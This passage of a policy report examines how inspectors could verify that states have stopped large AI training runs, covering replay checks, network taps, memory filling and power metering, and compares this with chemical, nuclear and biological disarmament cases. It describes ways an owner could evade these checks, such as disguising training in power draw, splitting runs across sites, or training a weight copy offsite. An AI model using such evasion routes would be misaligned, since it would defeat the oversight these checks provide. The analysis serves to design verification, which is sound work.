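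The number of random checks needed to detect a given share of false work doesn't depend on how much work the data centre does. If 3,000 checks all pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the work was false. But 0.1% of the world's chips at the end of 2025 would be 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could do $10^{24}$ FLOP in 14 hours. To rule out a year-long run on 32 chips with the same confidence, inspectors would need about 1.9 million checks a year, or 5,200 a day. That is more than the number of physical inspections in Shavit's scheme, but computers would do these checks, and the draft's estimate is that millions of pieces of work would be screened each day.

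This arithmetic assumes that hidden work shows up in the traffic, but a group of chips that trains a small model and keeps it may send out nothing unusual. To address this, the draft proposes comparing what the chips produced with what they could have produced, since chips that spend half their time training answer fewer requests. The research on that comparison was unpublished when Cankaya wrote. Declared training, such as approved updates to the joint successor, is also harder to log than ordinary use, because the tap has to surround the whole training cluster or copy the traffic on the very fast links inside it.

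An owner might also try to get data out without using the cable, such as by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than stopping them entirely. At one kilobit a second, sending out a 1.05-terabyte model would take 266 years, so a leak this small matters little for weights.

### Exact replay

Repeating a computation is only useful if an honest repeat gives the same answer. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504:

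$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 1, \qquad 65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 0.$$

The second sum loses the 1 because $-65503$ rounds to $-65504$. Different chips add in different orders, and an AI model does trillions of additions.

Inspectors could tolerate small differences, as Shavit's test does with $\varepsilon$. But a cheating owner can exploit this tolerance, so several groups have tried to remove it. Badash and colleagues worked out exactly how three generations of Nvidia chips add and round, then reproduced their matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. The auditor only needs to know which type of chip the owner used. Matrix multiplication is most, but not all, of the computation in a neural network.

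In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that standard software for running trained models gave identical results every time if he fixed the type of chip, the software versions, the weights, the way the model was split between chips, and the batch size (how many requests the chips handle together). The exceptions were some compressed models, whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one number per step. His program also reproduced a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights on an ordinary processor.

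The objection to exact replay is that it burdens the owner's whole software stack. Cankaya reports that an earlier method, which made results independent of batch size, reduced throughput by about 20%. Across 20 million H100-equivalents, that would mean losing the output of 4 million. His approach avoids this loss, but the owner has to archive every software version it runs and avoid code whose results depend on timing. In his tests, major updates to the mathematical libraries changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so an auditor who used the wrong version would see what looks like cheating. Ordinary network software also cuts data into packets differently each time, so the owner has to store all the traffic or write software that makes the packets repeatable.

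*OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run designed for auditing, shows that reproducing training requires the same data order as well as repeatable arithmetic. Ordinary software divides the training text differently when the number of machines changes, so an auditor with one machine would train on different batches than the original cluster did. The project arranged all the text in a single fixed sequence that doesn't depend on the size of the cluster.

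The best measured result on replaying training is from *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for customers. It reproduced all 2,100 training steps tested, bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and its special arithmetic changed the models' accuracy by at most 0.011 percentage points. The experiments also show that the training record has to identify the starting model, because without that information someone could swap the model undetected.

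These results answer part of the objection. Exact replay of a model in use seems to be a matter of careful record-keeping, but nobody has shown exact replay of training near the relevant scale. A model with 1.05 trillion weights is 75 times the size of the largest one in *ReplayAudit* and would train on thousands of chips at once.

False alarms are another problem at scale, because a failed match doesn't show whether cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray caused it. *ReplayAudit* had no false alarms in 15,000 honest cases, but the true rate could still be about one in 5,000. At 5,200 checks a day, that rate would lead to about one false accusation daily.

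### Filling the memory

Inspectors could also leave too little free memory for training. Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the chips must also store an update for each weight and running averages of past updates. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes per weight, while running the model takes one or two. Inspectors would require each chip to fill most of its memory with registered weights, and would check this with timed requests like those Monfared and colleagues use for random data.

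Suppose registered weights fill 70 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on each H100. A group of 128 chips then has 1.28 terabytes free, enough to train a model with up to 80 billion weights. This rules out training a new trillion-weight model but not the distilled model with 30 billion weights in the earlier example. Inspectors can't fill the rest, because serving users requires free memory to store their conversations. Some fine-tuning methods also train only a small addition to the original weights, which stay unchanged, so the registered weights would still be in memory when inspectors checked.

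The timing is also delicate, and according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, nobody has yet shown that a network probe can distinguish data in one server's main memory from data in its neighbour's. Filling memory looks most useful as an addition to slow external links, which stop groups from pooling their remaining memory.

### Reading the power meter

Chips that train a model together usually alternate in step between calculating and exchanging updates, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter outside the chips, designed to detect this rhythm in a data centre whose owner claims only to be running models. Over a long run, it detected most disguised training within a day, although one kind of disguise made it less effective.

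*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) analyzes 1,610 recordings from a current probe on a single chip's power supply, including 680 of work designed to mislead the probe. It concludes that a capable owner who accepts slower training can hide it from any classifier based on such recordings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings that the chip reports about itself, and its tests included 59 training jobs disguised as something else. In a dismantlement, inspectors would also have to worry that the owner had altered these readings.

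The two studies of power use conflict less than they seem to. A meter is more likely to detect training over a whole run than in a short recording, and concealing the training slows it down. If concealment made training ten times slower, the 90-day run on 128 chips would take about two and a half years. A suspicious power reading is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a site. Scher and Thiergart, who considered cheating by states, expected that it would be difficult to classify work by such measurements alone.

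### Why the boundary keeps moving

These methods work best when a dangerous model needs a huge training run in one place, which is becoming less true. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with about 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run. Companies have little reason to accept the inconvenience of splitting runs across sites without an agreement, but a state cheating on a ban would have a strong reason to do so. Inspectors might then have to monitor quite small data centres.

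Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training a model from using it. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the owner adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes to generating the attempts, which is the same work the chips do in ordinary use. At $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per token, $10^{24}$ FLOP would generate 500 billion tokens. A public service that generates a million tokens a second produces that many in under six days, so the attempts could be hard to spot among its traffic.

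Exact replay can help inspectors detect training that a looser comparison may miss. Once the owner adjusts the weights, the model's answers no longer come from the registered version, and a bit-for-bit repeat should reveal even a tiny change. But an owner could run only the registered model at a declared site, collect its attempts at training tasks there, and adjust a copy of the weights elsewhere. Every check at the declared site would pass unless the inspectors also judged what the tokens were for.

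The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025, took about a quarter as much and does better on most public tests of reasoning. Shavit noted that inspectors would have to sample more chips as this happens. If the compute for a given ability halved every year while the number of chips grew 2.5 times, the number of inspections would have to grow fivefold each year, from the 1.5 million in the earlier calculation to 7.5 million after one year. Limits on new chips would curb the growth in chip numbers, but better training methods are only ideas, and inspectors couldn't detect them by monitoring factories.

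### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine several of these methods in a six-layer scheme. They expect that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance largely independently of the others, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. The scheme covers only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
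|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own work | Some versions are common already, but severe security problems remain and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data that passes between chips | Can be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices, combined with re-execution | Can be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain unsolved |
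| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Ready to use, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Simple and precedented, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Each state's own agencies | Precedented, with unclear effectiveness |

According to Baker and colleagues, it will probably remain possible to evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people need little preparation, but they work only if someone talks, slips up or gets caught. The scheme is therefore a plan for a strong system that does not yet exist.

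Other estimates of readiness are similar. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of approaches they reviewed needed years of research. One approach they called especially promising was a secure processor mounted beside each chip, perhaps in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates ordinary inspections as possible now but notes they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for AI audits whose strictest level, meant to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

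### Declared sites and everywhere else

Network taps, slow links, memory checks and power meters work only in buildings where inspectors have installed them. Together they could support the claim that no large run is under way at the declared sites. Inspectors could make that claim more precise by naming a size and a period, such as no run above $10^{25}$ FLOP in the past month. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops the network tap in detail, excludes undeclared chips from its scope.

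Shavit's scheme comes closer to showing that training has ended everywhere, because it includes a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. Inspectors could then demand to see any listed chip, wherever its owner said it was. The directory could still miss smuggled chips and those sold before it existed. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can provide evidence of undeclared sites, but they can't show that none exist.

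A site with 5,000 undeclared H100s could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in a little over two days. Reaching the flagship's $5 \times 10^{26}$ would take the same site more than three years, but twenty such sites training together would need about two months if the links between them didn't slow them down. Inspectors can't verify that no run is under way anywhere, since fine-tuning a small model takes only a few chips. They could hope to show that any hidden run must be small or slow, within limits that depend on how many chips are missing from the register.

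## Declared and undeclared chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI than the INF Treaty, because it has 193 members and bans weapons whose ingredients civilian industry also uses. By 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, but at least two governments hid weapons from them.

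### Checking what a state hands over

A state must declare how much agent it has, where the agent is stored and which plants made it within 30 days after the convention takes effect for that state. Inspectors visit each store, check the number of munitions against the declaration, and seal or tag the munitions to be able to tell on a later visit whether anyone has moved them. They can also take samples. A gas chromatograph separates a sample into its components, and a mass spectrometer identifies each one from the weights of its molecular fragments. Samples that need closer study go to at least two outside laboratories.

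Chemical weapons are much easier to identify than AI models. A chemist can identify sarin, a nerve agent, without its owner's help, but an inspector can't recognise a flagship model by examining its weights.

The convention forbids states from destroying chemical weapons by burying them, dumping them in water or burning them in the open. Most destruction plants burned the agent in furnaces or neutralised it with other chemicals. While a plant was running, inspectors stayed on site around the clock. They followed munitions from storage, watched machines drain them, read the scales and flow meters, and had the waste tested for leftover agent.

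Inspectors weigh the agent to check whether any has gone missing on the way. If a plant drains 10,000 shells that should hold 3 kilograms each, they expect 30,000 kilograms. But if the scales are accurate to 1%, a thief could take 300 kilograms, or 100 shells' worth, without producing a clear discrepancy. Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes, of which 1% would be 400 tonnes. Inspectors therefore also had to count the shells and watch the plant empty them.

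Owners could destroy their production plants or, with the OPCW's permission, convert them to peaceful use. By 2023, states had declared 97 plants, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23. A converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than an ordinary factory, and inspectors can keep visiting it for ten years. A data centre would pass that test without any changes, because an ordinary data centre can already run a banned model.

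### The deadline

On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American chemical munition, a rocket filled with sarin. The OPCW (2023) then reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of declared chemical weapons since 1997. Inspectors verified 358 tonnes of that in 2023, according to the OPCW (2024). The United States and Russia had declared nearly all of the total, and six other states had declared the rest.

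The convention gave its members until 29 April 2007 to destroy their chemical weapons, and allowed extensions only until 29 April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017, more than five years after the later date, and the United States finished more than 11 years after it. Nayan (2023), in *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States*, points out that the United States did meet a revised deadline, which had moved several times.

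These delays did little harm to verification, because the weapons were in known stores under inspection, where nobody could duplicate them. An AI model awaiting deletion is a greater risk, since its owner could copy it at any time.

William LaPlante, a US defence official, called this the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction, according to Israel National News. The declared total excludes any stocks in Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* lists as the four states outside the convention. It also excludes whatever members concealed, so inspectors could verify the destruction of all declared weapons without knowing how many others remained.

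### Syria's declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, by American estimates. The United States threatened air strikes. Under American and Russian pressure, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country in 2014, and specialists destroyed some on an American ship at sea and the rest in other countries. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria had declared.

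The OPCW's decision of September 2013 gave inspectors unusually wide powers, letting them visit any site that a member state linked to the programme unless the organisation's head thought the visit unwarranted. They soon found gaps in Syria's declaration, which Syria amended repeatedly. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors have raised 26 issues since 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026. Many of the unresolved issues involve large quantities of agent or munitions that Syria may never have declared.

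The OPCW's investigators concluded that Syrian forces used sarin again in March 2017, when the air force dropped it on the town of Ltamenah, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country. After a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile, because the impurities matched. Investigators could make this comparison only because inspectors had earlier sampled the declared stock.

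Inspectors could prepare for a similar comparison by recording a model's answers to a secret set of questions before it is deleted. They could then put the same questions to any suspicious system discovered later, but only if its owner allowed it.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, its governing body of 41 states, gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended its voting rights. By then inspectors had good evidence that Syria's declaration was false, but they still couldn't say where the missing weapons were.

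### After Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities gave inspectors access to sites, documents and former weapons scientists. The declared programme had 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported that it had begun a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

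By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these locations, and they thought Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. At the same rate, 100 locations would include about 20 that Syria should have declared, nearly as many as the 26 it listed. The true rate may well be lower, since inspectors probably started with the most suspicious places.

Syria's new government reported 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but they were gone when inspectors arrived in January 2026. At a scrapyard, the inspectors saw pieces that may have come from the cylinders, according to the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria's Chemical-Weapons Programme*. At another site, they took samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in the samples.

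The largest find came in May, at undeclared sites in Syria's coastal north and centre. Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered* reported that Syrian teams working with the inspectors located more than 70 rockets and bombs and raw ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026).

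In June Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production plant, two stores, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the OPCW restored Syria's rights, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria's case since 2014. The American representative described the bombs awaiting destruction as empty at a Security Council meeting in September, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), so destroying them provides little evidence about the agent that may still be missing.

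The search continues. By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that in early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

Even a government that wants to tell the truth may be unable to complete its declaration. Lennie Phillips, who once led an OPCW team in Syria, told the Security Council in March that the new government had no institutional knowledge of the old programme. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* quotes the foreign minister on other obstacles, including landmines and records that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed. Israel also bombed known chemical weapons stocks after Assad fell, to keep them from extremists, according to the Arms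 Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Bombing may destroy weapons, but inspectors must then search through rubble and unexploded ordnance for stocks they could otherwise have counted.

Russia, Assad's main ally, disputes this account. Its delegate said in March that inspectors were looking for "supposedly concealed" things so they could accuse the former government on the West's behalf. In September, after the May discoveries, Russia welcomed the progress but still blamed the OPCW's staff for ten years of delay. An AI agreement between great powers would face the same difficulty, because a party that wanted to protect a cheat could question the inspectors' motives whatever they found.

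### Libya, Albania and Russia

For years Libya appeared to be a disarmament success while hiding some of its chemical weapons. Muammar Gaddafi's government gave up its weapons programmes voluntarily in 2003, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, which blisters skin and lungs. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities told the OPCW about a further stock. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and identified several hundred artillery shells as chemical weapons. Libya finished destroying its mustard agent, including the undeclared part, in early 2014.

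Libya and Syria both declared stocks of chemical weapons, and after each government fell, its successor revealed more. Routine inspections had not found the hidden weapons while the old governments were in power. Two dictatorships are a poor sample of the convention's members, but these cases are a reason not to assume that the other members' declarations are complete.

A state can forget that it has a stockpile. Albania had been a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention for about five years when, in 2002, its officials found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in bunkers, left over from the communist era. Albania declared the stock and in 2007 became the first state to finish destroying what it had declared. If officials in a small country could overlook 16 tonnes of chemical agent, it would not seem surprising for a state to forget a backup of a model's weights.

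In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after contact with the same poison. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered by Britain in November 2026, attributes these poisonings to Russia, along with that of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. It adds that Russia highly likely killed Navalny in 2024 with a different toxin, epibatidine. Russia denies responsibility.

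If Britain is right that Russia was behind the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, Russia may have kept some Novichok out of its declaration, or its chemists may have made more afterwards. An assassination takes only a tiny amount of agent, which a small laboratory could make if its staff knew the method. The convention could remove 40,000 tonnes of agent, but it could not remove that knowledge. Novichoks were not on the convention's lists until members added them in 2019, but it already banned them as weapons, because it covers any toxic chemical intended for that use.

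### Challenge inspections

The OPCW's routine inspections cover only sites that members have declared, including civilian chemical plants, where it plans 241 inspections in 2027. The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state can't refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

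The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival and let it inside within 108 hours. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours. The state can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit which rooms the inspectors enter, but it has to try to answer their concerns in some other way.

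No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested one. After an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed more than 40 people in 2018, members relied on the OPCW's fact-finding mission instead. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called a request "uncharted territory".

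Part of the explanation is that an accuser has a lot to lose. Suppose an accuser is 70% sure that a site holds weapons, and that inspectors would find them 80% of the time if they were there. The search succeeds with a probability of $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ and comes back empty with a probability of 0.44. After an empty search, the accuser should still believe that the site holds weapons with a probability of

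$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3} \approx 0.32.$$

If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would say publicly that they had cleared it. The accuser might also have revealed how its spies learned of the site, and could expect a demand to search one of its own sites in return. The accuser must also name a location to search. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison, which it could do from samples in England. To request a search for the source, Britain would have had to know which Russian laboratory to name.

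If states use an inspection right only to make accusations, it may go unused for decades. The parties to an AI agreement could instead give each side a fixed number of searches at undeclared sites every year, as the INF Treaty did for listed sites, so that requests would be routine. Inspectors would also need to enter on much shorter notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to five days can pass between the first notice and inspectors' entry, which is long enough to copy a 1.05-terabyte model elsewhere and overwrite the drives that held it.

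### What the inspectors can still find

Five days is less useful to someone hiding nerve agent, because chemicals soak into soil, concrete and paint and break down into compounds that laboratories can recognise long afterwards. In 1992 human rights investigators collected soil from bomb craters at Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq that aircraft had attacked four years earlier. British government chemists found mustard agent and breakdown products of sarin in the soil. In Syria, while Assad was still in power, samples also gave inspectors evidence of agents missing from the declaration, as Italy told the other members.

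A trace of a chemical agent shows that the agent was once at a site, but not where the rest went, which is why questions about Syria's chemical weapons stayed open for so long. The trace still gives inspectors a reason to keep asking and makes a lie harder to maintain. A drive that once held an AI model retains no such trace after it is properly overwritten, and if the owner shreds and replaces the drive, inspectors have nothing to sample.

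Many of the recent leads in Syria came from documents, interviews and cooperative officials. An AI programme leaves similar evidence, including chip invoices, electricity bills, messages between engineers and the memories of people who built it. Inspectors got free access to the Syrian evidence only after the government that was hiding it lost power.

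## Proving a programme is gone: South Africa and Iraq

South Africa and Iraq destroyed secret weapons before any inspector had seen them, and then had to convince inspectors that the weapons were gone. South Africa largely succeeded, but Iraq failed even though most of what it said about the destruction was true. A power that deleted its AI models before signing an agreement would face the same problem.

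### South Africa's six devices

By late 1989 South Africa had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. They used a simple design that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle them. Workers melted down the uranium and returned it to the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC). South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from having nuclear weapons, on 10 July 1991, and the last of the uranium reached the AEC that September.

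In October 1991 South Africa gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and sites without disclosing that some of the uranium had come from bombs. Stumpf, who headed the AEC and chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, argued that the treaty didn't require this disclosure because it applies only from the day a state joins (Stumpf 1995). De Klerk told parliament about the devices on 24 March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying most of the classified documents.

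Inspectors already had reason to suspect a weapons programme. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a conversation among former inspectors published by the American national laboratory PNNL, the team leader, Demetrius Perricos, recalls that South Africa had too much highly enriched uranium to have made it only as fuel for its research reactor. If de Klerk had stayed silent, the inspectors would have had to raise the matter themselves. They could still weigh the uranium after the bombs were gone.

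### Balancing the uranium

Weighing the uranium in the vault couldn't show whether the enrichment plant had produced more. Natural uranium is about 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of uranium with more U-235 and a large amount with less, called tails. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys U-235, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out:

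$$x_F F = x_H H + x_L L + x_T T.$$

Here $F$, $H$, $L$ and $T$ are the masses of the feed, highly enriched product, low-enriched product and tails, and each $x$ is the share of U-235 in that material. If the right-hand side is smaller than the left, some U-235 is missing.

The AEC had measured its enriched uranium carefully. It had paid little attention to the tails, which were worth almost nothing, although they contained far more U-235 in total. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, used a figure of 370,643 kilograms of tails containing 0.456% U-235, with an uncertainty of 0.071 percentage points. At two standard deviations, the uncertainty in the amount of U-235 was

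$$2 \times 0.00071 \times 370{,}643 \approx 526\ \text{kilograms}.$$

Cochran calculated that the plant's highly enriched uranium should have contained about 758 kilograms of U-235, so the uncertainty of 526 kilograms was more than two thirds of the amount inspectors were trying to check. At up to 54 kilograms per device, 526 kilograms was enough for nearly ten devices.

The actual gap was much smaller. The AEC had said publicly that the uncertainty was more than five times the discrepancy, from which Cochran inferred a gap of 88 to 105 kilograms, or about two devices' worth. Measurement error alone could easily produce a gap of that size. But if South Africa had hidden 105 kilograms, a test of the balance that gave a false alarm 5% of the time would have caught it only about one time in ten.

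The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies at both of the country's enrichment plants. Over the following year, inspectors rechecked the records of particular operating periods and shutdowns at the plant that had made the bomb material. They also made a second estimate, based on the operating records, of how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (September 1993) concluded that the remaining discrepancy was within normal uncertainty and that the declared amount was consistent with the plant's capacity. Cochran still wanted the tails measured more accurately, since only South Africa knew whether the missing U-235 was really in them. This was possible because the cylinders holding the tails were still there.

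### Old records and a shed in the desert

The second estimate depended on the accuracy of the operating records. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors gave samples to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and other features and all reached the same result. The inspectors then reconstructed 15 years of operation with hand calculators. One inspector told PNNL that he never doubted the records, because he came to recognise the quirks of the people who had written them and didn't think anyone could fake those.

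Visits to sites were less reliable. In 1992 the inspectors asked to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert. Their hosts showed them a corrugated metal shed and said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing, which was accurate because South Africa had never tested a device there. But Stumpf later wrote that in 1987 the government had built a corrugated iron shed over one of two test shafts at the site. The inspectors had probably stood on top of that shaft. After de Klerk's announcement, they returned and watched workers fill both shafts with sand and concrete.

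The inspectors also interviewed the programme's main staff and compared the serial numbers on surviving weapon parts with the log books for each device. South Africa didn't want weapons experts to see its designs, so Perricos and one colleague who could follow the Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault checking the papers. Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device, or how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experimental devices.

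One of the IAEA team's practical tests of destruction was whether anyone could restore an item faster or more cheaply than they could design or build it again. This test would suit AI models well, because a deleted model would count as destroyed only if no copy survived and its owner would have to train it again.

After checking the papers, the inspectors wanted them destroyed too, because they explained how to build the weapons. Trucks took them into the desert to be burned. Perricos acknowledged that there might have been other copies.

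South Africa made verification unusually easy, but it still took a long time. The AEC's seven-person team spent four years on its initial report, according to VCDNP's *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme*. The IAEA needed 22 missions and more than 150 inspections to reach its 1993 conclusion, and was still looking into the discrepancy at the second plant at the time. Cirincione (2004) wrote that questions would remain until South Africa was completely transparent. Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states where all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. The IAEA draws that conclusion only for states that have accepted wider inspections, which South Africa did not do until 2002.

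### Iraq's unwitnessed destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared some and secretly destroyed much of the rest. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003, judged that Iraq had destroyed its remaining chemical weapons by the end of 1991, most of them in July. Iraq told UN inspectors about some of the secret destruction in March 1992 but kept hiding its biological programme. It admitted making biological weapons only in 1995, the year Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

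Iraq destroyed the weapons in secret and so lost its best evidence that they were gone. Inspectors had to work from rubble, incomplete papers and the records of foreign suppliers. This worked well for missiles. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 missiles of the banned type, and UN inspectors accounted for all but two.

Anthrax was much harder to verify. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed them in 1991. Inspectors estimated that it could have made about three times as much with the growth medium it had imported to feed the bacteria. This gave them an upper limit on production but didn't show how much Iraq had made or how much was left. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had given no convincing evidence of the destruction.

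The next day President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had once had the materials for more than 25,000 litres of anthrax and had given no evidence of destroying them. A week later his Secretary of State, Colin Powell, estimated that Iraq had at least 100 tons of chemical agent. But in February Blix warned the Security Council against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed.

Let $h$ be the probability that a state is hiding weapons, before anyone asks it for proof, and let $d$ be the probability that a state which really did destroy its weapons can't prove it. If a state that is hiding weapons can never produce proof, then

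$$P(\text{hiding} \mid \text{no proof}) = \frac{h}{h + (1-h)\,d}.$$

Suppose that $h$, the initial probability that a state is hiding weapons, is 50%. If $d$, the probability that an honest state cannot prove destruction, is 5%, a lack of proof raises the probability of hiding to 95%. If $d$ is 80%, it rises only to 56%. The Bush administration argued as if $d$ were small, but a government that had secretly poured anthrax into the ground would have had little evidence of having done so.

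The Survey Group had more than 1,200 experts and unlimited access to occupied Iraq, according to Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report* (2004). Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war. The group did find a few old chemical munitions and expected that others might turn up. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 old chemical warheads, shells and bombs by 2011, so even an occupying army had been unable to produce a complete account.

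For a deleted AI model, $d$ is close to 100%, because an honest state can never show that it has no other copy. If an agreement treated missing proof as a violation, honest states would therefore be found in violation along with dishonest ones.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

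Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had run it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied that the work was offensive. In 1992 Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. Russia later allowed visits to some civilian sites but never opened its military laboratories, and the US State Department still accuses it of keeping an offensive programme.

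Defectors can also be wrong. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile biological weapons laboratories that Powell presented to the Security Council. Two trailers the coalition captured in 2003 were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

Biological agents resemble model weights more closely than uranium does, because someone can grow a large stock of anthrax from one saved vial and much of the equipment has civilian uses. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom might have talked, while hiding a copy of a model could take only one or two people.

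### Chip-hours as a material balance

South Africa's claim was believable because inspectors could compare the enriched uranium it had produced with the amount that remained, and because it had records made at the time, gave inspectors open access and had a reason to cooperate. For AI, the closest substitute for this material balance is for inspectors to estimate how much computation a party's chips could have performed, subtract the declared work and ask about any difference. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, and would use power meters and similar sensors to estimate the total.

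Suppose a party has 100,000 H100s that each do $10^{15}$ operations a second. In a year they do

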